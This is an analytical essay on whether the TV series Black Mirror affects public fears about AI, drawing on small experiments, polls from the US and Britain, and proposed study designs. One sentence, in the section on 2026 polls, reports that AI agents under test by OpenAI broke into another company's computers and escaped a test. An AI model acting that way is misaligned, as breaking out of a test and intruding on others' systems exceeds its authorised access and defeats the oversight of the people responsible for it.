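An experiment avoids the problem of who chooses to watch, because the researcher decides who sees what. Brandt, in *Empathetic Concern and Attitudes towards Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, showed clips from "White Christmas" to 102 American college students with an average age of 19. He described Greta's copy to them as a "True AI" meant to work as a personal assistant. He assigned each student at random to one of three lengths of the same sequence:

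- the copy learns what she is (four and a half minutes);
- the same, and then Matt breaks her will (ten minutes);
- all of that, and then she runs Greta's house (twelve minutes).

Afterwards the students rated how sympathetic and concerned they felt towards the copy. Those who saw the longest version felt significantly more concern than those who saw the shortest. After Brandt had allowed for how much each student generally cared about other people's misfortunes, the length of the clip accounted for about 8 per cent of the remaining variation in concern.

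The students' general opinions didn't vary with the clip. On a six-point scale, their average agreement was 4.50 that such an AI deserves not to be treated cruelly, 3.10 that humans should be able to own one, and 3.02 that humanity will be better off with it. The clip also didn't affect how likely they thought it was that such an AI would ever exist.

Viewers unsurprisingly pity a character more after watching her suffer, but that doesn't mean they will worry about digital minds the next day. Nor do the unchanged opinions show that the episode has no effect on beliefs. Every student saw at least the first four and a half minutes, and that scene alone might have changed all their minds equally. Detecting such a change would have required a group that watched something else.

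Another problem is that 67 of Brandt's original 169 participants didn't complete the survey, so Brandt removed them. If students who felt nothing for the copy were more likely to abandon a twelve-minute clip than a four-minute one, those who remained in the longest-clip group would be more sympathetic to begin with. That could explain the difference in concern even if the clip had no effect on it.

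Appel and colleagues ran a better-designed test with a different film. They randomly assigned 56 young adults, most of them women, to watch one of two full-length films from 2012. *Robot & Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief and the robot that looks after him. The control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is about journalists investigating a man who says he has built a time machine. The researchers excluded anyone who already knew either film, and questioned participants straight after the screening and again two weeks later.

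People who had watched *Robot & Frank* had a clearer idea of what a humanoid robot is. Those with a clearer idea felt a closer link between such robots and themselves, and those who felt that link were more willing to buy or use one. The pattern was still there after two weeks. But only the film was assigned at random. The later steps are correlations between people's answers, so it is less certain that the film made anyone want a robot.

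The direction of the result fits the story, which is about a friendship. Appel and colleagues think fiction gives people a way to make sense of technology they have never encountered, and in this case the story reassured them. A *Black Mirror* episode might lead people to a more frightening view. Or it might make an unfamiliar device seem more normal, as the 2024 survey's link between science fiction viewing and support for mind uploading weakly suggests.

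### An experiment that would settle it

A convincing test would combine Brandt's choice of programme with the control film and second questionnaire that Appel and colleagues used. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of recent experiments on whether entertainment changes public opinion, so researchers already know how to run such studies.

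Researchers would struggle to find many people who have never seen a fictional AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 per cent of people had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator*. But researchers could recruit people who hadn't seen *Black Mirror* and measure its added effect on their beliefs. They would tell participants that the study was about television drama in general, ask about their worries a few weeks beforehand, and then randomly assign them to four groups.

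| What the group watches | What an effect would look like, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| "Common People" | More worry about companies that control a device people depend on |
| "Plaything" | More worry about a misaligned superintelligence |
| Six episodes about near-term harms, one a week | More worry about new technology in general, including devices that no episode showed |
| A control drama, equally sad, with no new technology | |

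The control drama has to be sad because a bleak hour of television may make people gloomier about everything. The single episodes test transportation, and the six-week course is a modest test of cultivation. "Plaything" tests whether *Black Mirror* could have spread fear of a superintelligence if it had told that kind of story more often.

Everyone would rate their worry from 0 to 10 about surveillance, manipulation, deepfakes, conscious copies of people, misaligned superintelligence and a few things unrelated to technology, such as crime. They would do this right after their last episode and again eight weeks later, because a story fresh in the mind can briefly affect answers without changing beliefs. Separate ratings would let people report more worry about one danger without reporting less about another. The researchers would have to keep surveying people who stopped watching, and count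 them in their assigned group, so that dropouts didn't distort the comparison.

The study would need to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose that answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and that the researchers want to detect a difference of half a point, which is a fifth of a standard deviation. To have an 80 per cent chance of finding it at the usual 5 per cent threshold, each group needs about

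*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392 people.

If a quarter of participants skip the final questionnaire, the four groups need about 2,100 people in total at the start. Brandt had about 34 students in each group, enough to reliably detect only differences of around 0.7 standard deviations or more. He could easily have missed a real but moderate change in their general opinions.

Even this experiment would miss people who know the phrase "like something out of *Black Mirror*" but have never watched an episode. A cheaper experiment could test the phrase by itself. Researchers would give two random groups the same news article about a new product, add the phrase to one group's version, and ask both groups whether they would buy the product or want it regulated. Young and Carpenter ran a similar experiment with the words "killer robots" and found that the label had no measurable effect on people's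 opinions.

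## Did public fears about AI change as the series spread?

Fear of AI has grown in the United States and Britain since *Black Mirror* began. The sharpest rises came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By then, Netflix had not released a new episode for more than three years. Americans were also more worried in 2023 than in 2015 that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

### What Americans fear in 2026

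The most detailed ranking comes from YouGov's *AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,099 Americans conducted in spring. Each respondent rated their concern about "the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) resulting in" ten harms chosen at random from a list of 15. A separate question covered the possibility that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| Possible result of AI, in the survey's words | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
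|---|---|---|
| "The spread of misleading video and audio deep fakes" | 63% | 81% |
| "A decline of human oversight in decision-making" | 57% | 80% |
| "The erosion of personal privacy" | 54% | 81% |
| "Manipulation of human behavior" | 53% | 80% |
| "An increase in the power of surveillance states" | 52% | 75% |
| "A decrease of face-to-face social interactions" | 47% | 78% |
| "The replacement of human jobs" | 45% | 76% |
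| "The creation of harmful weapons" | 44% | 72% |
| The end of the human race (separate question) | 18% | 45% |

About 730 people rated each of the first eight harms, which gives a margin of error of nearly five percentage points. Deepfakes probably rank first, but the next four could easily change places in another sample. If people who are only somewhat concerned are included, the ranking almost disappears, because at least 72 per cent are concerned about every harm in the table except extinction.

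The high figure for human oversight is hard to interpret because some people may have been thinking of a rogue superintelligence, and others of a bank that lets software reject loan applications. The same is true of a poll in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), in which eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults. Seventy-one per cent thought AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3 per cent thought AI would make it more secure.

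People worry more about jobs in general than about their own. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79 per cent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years. But only 14 per cent of the workers in YouGov's survey were very concerned that AI would eliminate their job or cut their hours or pay. Similarly, most Americans are concerned that AI will reduce face-to-face contact, yet Gottfried and colleagues found that only 7 per cent of adults thought chatbots hurt their own relationships. Six per cent thought chatbots helped, 35 per cent saw no difference, and most of the others didn't use them.

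*Black Mirror* is more about technology in general than about AI. In early 2026, YouGov also asked 2,177 Americans about technology in general. They were most concerned about its effect on misinformation (84 per cent) and personal privacy (83 per cent), followed by children's development (79 per cent) and government surveillance (76 per cent). Forty-one per cent were concerned that some technology would end the human race. Fifty-three per cent thought social media had been bad for society, and 43 per cent thought the same of AI.

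*Black Mirror* is usually about surveillance, privacy and social media, and none of its 34 stories is mainly about machines replacing workers. Yet four in five Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, so a fear can evidently become very common without the series spreading it.

### Britain, Asia and Latin America

British fears look similar. In June 2026 Britain's Office for National Statistics (2026) asked 3,510 people how AI could harm their lives, and let them choose several answers. Eighty-one per cent chose difficulty in telling whether news is fake, 77 per cent the use of their data without consent, and 63 per cent a greater risk of cybercrime. Nearly half of those under 50 thought AI could put their job at risk, compared with 4 per cent of those aged 70 and over.

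Asking people about their own lives steers them towards everyday harms. In December 2025, YouGov asked British adults about humanity instead, and 75 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten it. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten respondents were worried about AI's economic effects and one in five thought it would create civil unrest.

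Britons are more anxious about AI than most. Ipsos' *The British reserve* describes a survey of 32 countries in which 62 per cent of Britons, against an average of 50 per cent, said that products and services using AI made them nervous. Only 29 per cent were excited by them. People in Asia and Latin America are on average more excited about such products and more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, according to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*.

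Netflix released the third series of *Black Mirror* in nearly all of these countries on the same day in 2016, so access to the show can't explain why their feelings about AI differ so much today. Britain had the show five years earlier than most, but Britons also differ from Indonesians or Mexicans in many other ways that could affect those feelings, such as age and economic growth.

### How the question changes the answer

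Most Americans or hardly any seem troubled by the idea that AI could end humanity, depending on the question. The 73 per cent in the next table comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which followed a summer of warnings about rogue AI agents. The figures for voters come from a poll of 3,008 people described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The question with a list of causes is from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

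| Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Could future AI systems potentially threaten human survival? | US adults, September 2026 | 73% concerned |
| Will AI cause the end of the human race? | US adults, spring 2026 | 45% concerned |
| Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | US voters, May–June 2026 | 27% said it was likely |
| Which things, up to three, are most likely to cause human extinction? | US adults, August 2025 | 16% picked robots or AI |
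| What are your top two issues? | US voters, May–June 2026 | 6% named AI |

"Could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end", so more people can say it concerns them. The first two polls were also about five months apart, and AI was often in the news between them, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

When people choose disasters from a list, their answers depend on what else is on it. In August 2025, 55 per cent of Americans picked nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change, 26 per cent a pandemic and 22 per cent an asteroid. Someone seriously worried about AI could still pick three of those. Similarly, a quarter of the voters in Jain's poll thought AI would probably wipe out humanity but didn't put it among their top two issues. They may think that politicians can do more about rent than about superintelligence, so the poll doesn't show that they "don't care",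 as the headline put it.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) describes earlier work in which it asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 per cent, but the median was around 15 per cent, so half of the respondents thought the chance was at least that high. Depending on which figure it used, a newspaper could truthfully report that the public dismisses the danger or takes it very seriously.

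Survey results also depend on which answers are offered. In a poll covered by RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people most often named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI (29 per cent), followed by blackouts (24 per cent) and job losses (21 per cent). Few other surveys offer electricity as an answer. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) listed technology alongside unrelated fears. It found that 50.7 per cent of people were afraid of companies tracking their personal data and 49.2 per cent of AI replacing people at work, compared with 69.1 per cent who were afraid of corrupt government officials.

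Pollsters have also asked whether people worry more about humans misusing AI or about AI acting on its own. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. Two weeks earlier, a survey in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) let respondents choose both. Most worried about both, though more of them worried about human users. The majority's answer is close to Brooker's view that people are the problem, but people could also reach that view through their own experience, such as receiving a fraudulent phone call.

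People seldom bring up AI catastrophe unprompted. When Brewer and colleagues asked Americans in 2020 what first came to mind about AI, few described a danger. YouGov (2023) found that 17 per cent of Britons said they thought first of its apocalyptic potential, while 52 per cent thought first of everyday matters such as its effect on jobs and society. Most people who say they are concerned about extinction probably don't think about it until a pollster asks.

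### What repeated questions show

Survey answers depend so much on wording that only a question repeated in the same words can show whether fear of AI has grown. Such questions are rare, as Our World in Data points out, and few were first asked before ChatGPT's release.

The oldest figures are in Monmouth University Poll (2023), which repeated several questions from April 2015, including one that another firm had asked in 1987. YouGov has asked Britons about causes of extinction since 2016, and since 2023 it has asked Americans whether AI will end the human race. Pew Research Center (2026) gives yearly figures since 2021 for the share of Americans who are "more concerned than excited" about the growing use of AI in daily life. The table lists these results alongside new episodes and other events that might have alarmed people.

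| Question and period | Change | *Black Mirror* | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: AI would do more harm than good, 1987 to April 2015 | 39% to 42% | Channel 4 from 2011, American Netflix from December 2014 | Snowden disclosures, 2013 |
| US: worried that AI could threaten the human race's existence, April 2015 to January 2023 | 44% to 55% | Series three to five | Cambridge Analytica, 2018; ChatGPT, November 2022 |
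| Britain: AI is a likely cause of extinction, 2016 to February 2022 | 5% to 7% | Series three to five | Cambridge Analytica |
| Britain: the same, February 2022 to about May 2023 | 7% to 17% | Nothing new | ChatGPT; public statements on extinction |
| US: more concerned than excited, 2022 to 2023 | 38% to 52% | Series six, June 2023 | ChatGPT; public statements on extinction |
| US: concerned that AI will end the human race, April 2023 to December 2024 | 46% to 36% | Series six | Chatbots become familiar |
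| US: the same, March to June 2025 | 37% to 43% | Series seven, April 2025 | New AI products |
| US: AI will do more harm than good in daily life, March to September 2026 | 55% to 53% | Nothing new | AI agents escape a test; first state lawsuit against OpenAI |

The question from 1987 is useful because it long predates the series. The share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good was 39 per cent then and 41 per cent in January 2023. The share who expected more good than harm fell from 20 per cent in 1987 to 11 per cent in April 2015 and 9 per cent in 2023. But *Black Mirror* had been on American Netflix for only four months by April 2015, so it can have contributed very little to most of that decline.

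Between 2015 and 2023, when the series became famous in America, the share of Americans worried that AI might threaten humanity's existence rose by 11 percentage points. The share who thought intelligent machines would hurt jobs and the economy barely changed, from 72 to 73 per cent. If the series had turned Americans away from the larger danger, one would expect the opposite. The 2023 poll has a margin of error of 5.7 points, but the 11-point rise is probably too large to be sampling error. Worry might still have risen further without the series.

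Two other Monmouth University Poll results concern subjects that *Black Mirror* has dramatised. Opposition to armed drones that select which buildings to attack on their own rose from 54 to 63 per cent. "Metalhead" came out between the two polls, but so did years of news about real drones. By contrast, in 2023, more than six years after the third series, 54 per cent of Americans thought it was a good idea to use facial recognition to identify and monitor people entering places such as stadiums.

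In Britain, the share of people who told YouGov that AI was a likely cause of extinction barely changed in the six years to February 2022, although Black Mirror had been on British television since 2011. It then jumped ten points before series six came out. Support for government planning against threats from robots and AI grew more steadily, from about 27 per cent of Britons in 2016 to 44 per cent in 2022 and 64 per cent in 2023. Something was therefore making people more cautious before ChatGPT, and the series could have contributed to that.

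Americans' fear of extinction from AI fell after 2023 and then rose again. In April 2023, 46 per cent of 20,810 adults told YouGov they were concerned about it. The figure was 36 per cent in December 2024, according to MarketingProfs, and had risen to 45 per cent by spring 2026. More general views of AI followed a similar path. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026. In Britain, the share who see more risks than benefits in AI stayed at about 25 per cent until August 2024, then reached 38 per cent in June 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics.

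Concern about extinction from AI has risen since 2015, with a dip in 2024. None of these long-running survey questions is specifically about losing control of AI, and people can fear extinction because they expect a dictator or a terrorist to misuse it. Fear of losing control has probably risen too, since a third of Americans now fear autonomous agents more than human misuse, but there is no survey from ten years ago with the same question to compare.

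### Which events fit the timing?

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for America's National Security Agency, revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting phone and internet data on a vast scale. No American broadcaster had shown *Black Mirror* yet, so the series didn't cause the fear of surveillance that some Americans developed that summer. In 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Netflix had released four series by then. Either scandal could explain much of today's concern about privacy. None of the repeated questions above measures fear of surveillance from before 2011, so they can't show how much of the concern came from the scandals rather than the series.

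The release of ChatGPT best fits the timing of the rise in concern. It gave millions of people their first conversation with a capable AI, and within months prominent researchers were warning about where the technology might lead. In May 2023 many of them signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, saying that preventing extinction from AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. YouGov linked the rise in concern in Britain to both ChatGPT and these warnings. Dramatic news can move opinion that fast. YouGov found that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the share of Britons who saw nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction rose from 43 to 61 per cent, while the figures for other causes hardly changed.

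The rise in concern in spring 2025 matches the series most closely. Series seven came out on 10 April, between the March and June surveys that YouGov (2025) compared. Besides the rise in concern about extinction, the share of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 per cent, about dependence on technology from 45 to 50 per cent, and about less face-to-face contact from 41 to 46 per cent. "Plaything" is about an AI takeover and "Common People" is about dependence, but this overlap doesn't show that the series caused the rise.

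But Americans' views of AI were already worsening before April. The share who expected it to have a negative effect on society rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 40 per cent in March 2025, before the new episodes came out. It was 41 per cent in April and 47 per cent in June. Each survey has a margin of error of about four points, so two surveys can differ by five or six points by chance alone.

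The events of 2026 had less effect on everyday attitudes to AI than one might expect. In March, 55 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026). In June Florida sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT, and in July AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Yet the share was almost the same in September, at 53 per cent. A question about daily life may not capture fear of rogue agents, though, and most of the state lawsuits against OpenAI came in October and November, after these polls.

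Worry about jobs seems to have driven much of the change between 2025 and 2026. In the March poll, 70 per cent of people expected AI to reduce job opportunities, 14 points more than a year before. The share of workers concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete fell from 24 per cent in 2023 to 21 per cent in 2025, then rose to 30 per cent in 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

### Why a matching trend would prove little

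Even if fear of surveillance had risen with every new series, Black Mirror might have been following public opinion. Brooker set out to write about the worries of his day, and a writer who is good at noticing them will produce episodes that match the polls, whether or not the episodes change anyone's mind.

Fear could also have made the series popular. People who already distrust their phones may be more likely to watch a drama about phones, and Netflix orders more of what people watch. Smartphones could also have caused both the fear and the show's popularity. Brooker took his title and many of his plots from them, and companies used them to track people in new ways. Smartphone sales probably match the growth of concern about privacy as closely as the number of *Black Mirror* episodes does.

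### How large an effect could a poll detect?

The series may also have had a real influence that no poll would pick up. Suppose that 30 per cent of adults have watched *Black Mirror*, and that watching it made 5 in every 100 of them name surveillance as a fear when they otherwise wouldn't have. Both numbers are invented for the sake of the example. The effect on the national figure would be

0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

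If *Black Mirror* raised the share of American adults who fear AI by 1.5 percentage points, that would be about four million more people, a large effect for a television drama. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a typical survey of 1,330 adults, has a margin of error of 3.5 points. To measure a change, researchers have to compare two such polls, which gives a combined margin of √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 4.9 points. A rise of 1.5 points would be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

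The Annenberg survey has a design effect of 1.68, which means that weighting the answers to represent the whole country makes the result less precise, as if the sample were 1.68 times smaller. With the same design effect, and a fear that about half the population shares, the sample needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change would be

*n* = 1.68 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.015² ≈ 29,000 people in each poll.

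Even YouGov's unusually large poll of April 2023 had only 20,810.

The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 percentage points between 2022 and 2023, and ChatGPT is a far simpler explanation for the rise than Black Mirror. If 30 per cent of adults were viewers and the series had caused the whole rise, it would have had to change the minds of 47 in every 100 viewers within about a year. None of the experiments on fiction and AI has found an effect close to that size. Viewers could also have passed the fear on to other people by calling things "so Black Mirror", in which case the series would have had to change fewer viewers' minds.

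### A test based on release dates

Countries got access to *Black Mirror* at different times, so researchers could separate its influence from worldwide trends. Britain had the series three years before it reached Netflix in the United States, and viewers in dozens of other places could watch it before the worldwide release in 2016. If the series made people more afraid of surveillance, that fear should have grown faster in countries that had the series than in countries that did not yet have it.

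Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose that fear of surveillance rose from 40 to 48 per cent in countries with early access, and from 36 to 42 per cent over the same years in countries without it. The estimated effect of the series would be

(48 − 40) − (42 − 36) = 2 percentage points.

The subtraction removes the effects of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the spread of smartphones, as well as lasting differences between the groups. It works only if fear would have grown equally fast in both groups without the series. Researchers could check whether fear grew equally fast in both before 2011. They could also repeat the calculation for fears of things the series doesn't feature, such as earthquakes or burglary. If *Black Mirror* appeared to affect those fears too, something else would be causing the difference.

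Snowden's disclosures are the biggest problem for this test, because they were mainly about American and British agencies and came out when Britain had the series but most countries didn't. The countries that got it early were also not a random selection. Netflix was attracted to wealthy countries with fast internet connections, where people had more devices to worry about. Since the comparison is between countries, interviewing more people in each one would help only up to a point, and an effect of 1.5 points could easily go undetected. Researchers would also need answers to the same survey question from many countries for every year since about 2008.

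The American release offers a cleaner comparison. In many countries *Black Mirror* arrived along with Netflix and hundreds of other programmes, but Americans had been streaming from Netflix for years before it added the series in December 2014. If any pollster surveyed the same Americans in autumn 2014 and again a year later, researchers could compare how fears changed among Netflix subscribers and among everyone else. Both groups had already heard about Snowden's disclosures, which were more than a year old by autumn 2014. The survey would need one question about surveillance and another about machines escaping human control, because the claim about *Black Mirror* concerns both fears.

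## Do near-term fears crowd out fear of superintelligence?

The evidence so far suggests that near-term fears probably don't crowd out fear of superintelligence. People who worry more about deepfakes or surveillance also tend to worry more about superintelligence, and warnings about human extinction don't reliably make people less concerned about everyday harms. But almost nobody has tested the reverse effect, which is the one claimed for *Black Mirror*, that everyday harms distract people from the larger danger.

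### Displacement, independence and spillover

If *Black Mirror* makes a viewer more afraid of surveillance, her fear of a misaligned superintelligence might fall, as the displacement hypothesis predicts, because more concern about one kind of AI risk leaves less for another. It might stay the same if the two fears are independent. It might also rise through spillover, because a viewer who has learned to distrust companies with her data may also distrust them with a superintelligence.

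| Hypothesis | In a survey, people more worried about near-term harms are | In an experiment, a story about near-term harms |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Less worried about superintelligence | Lowers worry about superintelligence |
| Independence | Neither more nor less worried about it | Leaves that worry unchanged |
| Spillover | More worried about it | Raises that worry |

Surveys are the weaker test, because some people worry about everything. Suppose that each person has a general level of anxiety, *g*, and an extra worry about near-term harms, *s*, which comes from watching the series. Suppose also that displacement is real, so that each point of *s* removes 0.3 points of fear of superintelligence:

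near-term worry = *g* + *s*

superintelligence worry = *g* − 0.3*s*

If *g* and *s* are unrelated and vary equally from person to person, the correlation between the two worries is

(1 − 0.3) / √(2 × 1.09) ≈ 0.47.

A survey would find that people who have one fear tend to have the other, even though the series was reducing one of the two. To detect the displacement, researchers would need to run an experiment or follow the same people over time.

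### Limited attention and the "finite pool of worry"

One argument that near-term fears crowd out fear of superintelligence is that attention is limited. A newspaper has one front page a day, and most people spend only a little time thinking about the state of the world. Agenda-setting is the power of media to influence which issues people think are important, rather than what they think about them. *Black Mirror* could draw attention away from superintelligence, without suggesting that it is harmless, by getting people to talk about something else. But agenda-setting depends on steady repetition, and a series that releases a few episodes every year or two can't provide much of it unless journalists keep using its title.

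The psychologist Elke Weber proposed a similar limit on emotion, the "finite pool of worry". On this theory, people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new threat reduces their concern about older ones. Researchers have mostly tested it on climate change. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports that concern about the climate did fall during the recession that began in 2008.

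The pandemic was a harder test of the theory, and survey results largely contradicted it. Evensen and colleagues questioned the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was just as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for themselves and their families, the average fell by only 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 to 0.064 per cent. More tweeting about other subjects could explain the whole drop only if the total number of tweets had more than doubled.

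Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change but worried about it no less. The researchers, who include Weber, concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

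*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Of those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56 per cent were highly worried about suffering from bad weather linked to climate change, compared with 44 per cent of those it had affected least. It looks as if worry about the war spilled over into worry about the climate instead of crowding it out. But people who choose the top of one scale may tend to choose the top of the next, and the respondents had not been asked the same questions before the invasion.

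Concern about one threat does sometimes displace concern about another, though this isn't a general rule. In one experiment that Błaszczyk and Dyczek review, Europeans who read about COVID-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than people who had read only about the climate.

If fears about AI work like fears about the climate, *Black Mirror* might lead people to talk less about superintelligence without reporting less fear of it in polls. Spillover may also be more likely with AI than with the climate, because the same few companies make chatbots and are trying to build a superintelligence, whereas a virus and a warming planet have little to do with each other.

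### What Hoes and Gilardi tested

Some critics say that warnings of existential risk distract the public from the damage AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose their predictions after seeing the results.

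Three groups of participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading differed in content but not in tone.

In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. They used all of these questions in the third experiment.

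The table shows how reading about existential threats changed people's ratings. The *p*-values are adjusted for the large number of tests, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
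| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, and they didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are positive, although only one is significant. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which is what we would expect if fear of catastrophe displaced concern about immediate harms. The larger third experiment did not reproduce that fall. Based on a calculation from its published *p*-value, the true change in the third experiment is probably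 between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. The second experiment included Britons and the third did not, so a difference between the two countries could explain the results, but chance is a simpler explanation.

People consistently thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich press release that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that the existential headlines clearly increased concern about immediate harms. That is too strong, since most of the increases could be due to chance.

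### The direction nobody has reported

A *Black Mirror* viewer gets the opposite treatment, with hours of stories about near-term harms and hardly anything about superintelligence. A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay made this point and saw no strong reason to assume that a result in one direction would hold in the other.

Near-term fears might crowd out fear of superintelligence, which is newer and less settled for most people. Fake videos and lost jobs are already familiar to most people, and familiar worries are hard to dislodge. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many Britons' pool of worry by the time of the pandemic. Near-term harms may have the same standing among fears about AI. However, people who have barely thought about superintelligence have little fear of it to lose.

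Data from Hoes and Gilardi's experiment could help answer this question. One group read only about immediate harms but also rated existential risks. If fear of immediate harms displaces fear of existential risks, this group's ratings should be lower than the control group's. The article plots the ratings in a chart, but its text gives no estimate of the difference. The data are public, so anyone could calculate it. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to report such a comparison.

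A result from headlines might not apply to drama. Five headlines take a minute or two to read and present a danger as real, while an episode lasts about an hour and presents it as fiction. A viewer of "Common People" may become far more absorbed in what happens to Amanda and Mike than a reader would be in headlines, or may dismiss it as just a story.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which the least. The 18 messages covered six themes. Those about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Respondents had to choose even between messages that moved them equally, so the results show how the themes ranked against each other, but not whether fear of one danger weakens fear of another.

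### Do the two fears go together?

In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI, from job losses to superintelligence. Travis M.'s *Study Report* found that all 120 pairs of concerns were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, so people who worried more about the other problems also tended to worry more about superintelligence. A single underlying factor, which he interprets as a person's overall concern about AI, accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Superintelligence still ranked 13th, according to *What's scaring people about AI?*, the shorter version of the study.

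These correlations count against the simplest form of displacement, in which people who fear surveillance don't fear superintelligence. They can't rule out the subtler form, since the invented example with a real displacement effect also gave a correlation of almost 0.5. Hoes and Gilardi's participants treated existential and immediate risks as distinct subjects. This is compatible with Travis M.'s result, because two fears can be distinct and still be correlated.

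The Clearer Thinking survey can also be used to test whether near-term fears crowd out fear of superintelligence. Each participant saw the 16 concerns in a random order, so some rated superintelligence near the start and others only after reading about scams, deepfakes and authoritarian surveillance. If they do, people who reached superintelligence late should have rated it lower. With only 403 participants, the test could miss a small effect.

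Some people seem to worry more than others about risks in general. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) analysed a Pew Research Center survey of 5,255 Americans from August 2024. People who were more concerned about one of bias, impersonation, privacy, false information, human connection or job losses tended to be more concerned about the others. People who were more concerned about AI also tended to think that speeding and drunk driving were bigger problems where they lived. A television series about AI is unlikely to have made people worry about drunk driving, so part of the correlation probably reflects temperament or a general outlook on risk. The survey had no question about losing control of AI.

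### Blaming the user

Even if *Black Mirror* doesn't reduce fear of AI, it could mislead people about the source of the danger. In most episodes, a person or company does the harm, so some viewers may conclude that a superintelligence would be safe as long as good people owned it. But even good owners might not be able to control a misaligned superintelligence.

Mowshowitz writes that some people who worry most about power falling into the wrong hands mistakenly assume that whoever builds an advanced AI can get it to do what they want, although nobody yet knows how to ensure that. A commenter on his essay reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about misaligned superintelligence, has complained that "modern small issues that obviously wouldn't kill everyone" derailed work on the larger danger. Another commenter fears that people who focus on a near-term harm will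 fix it and then let companies keep building more powerful systems.

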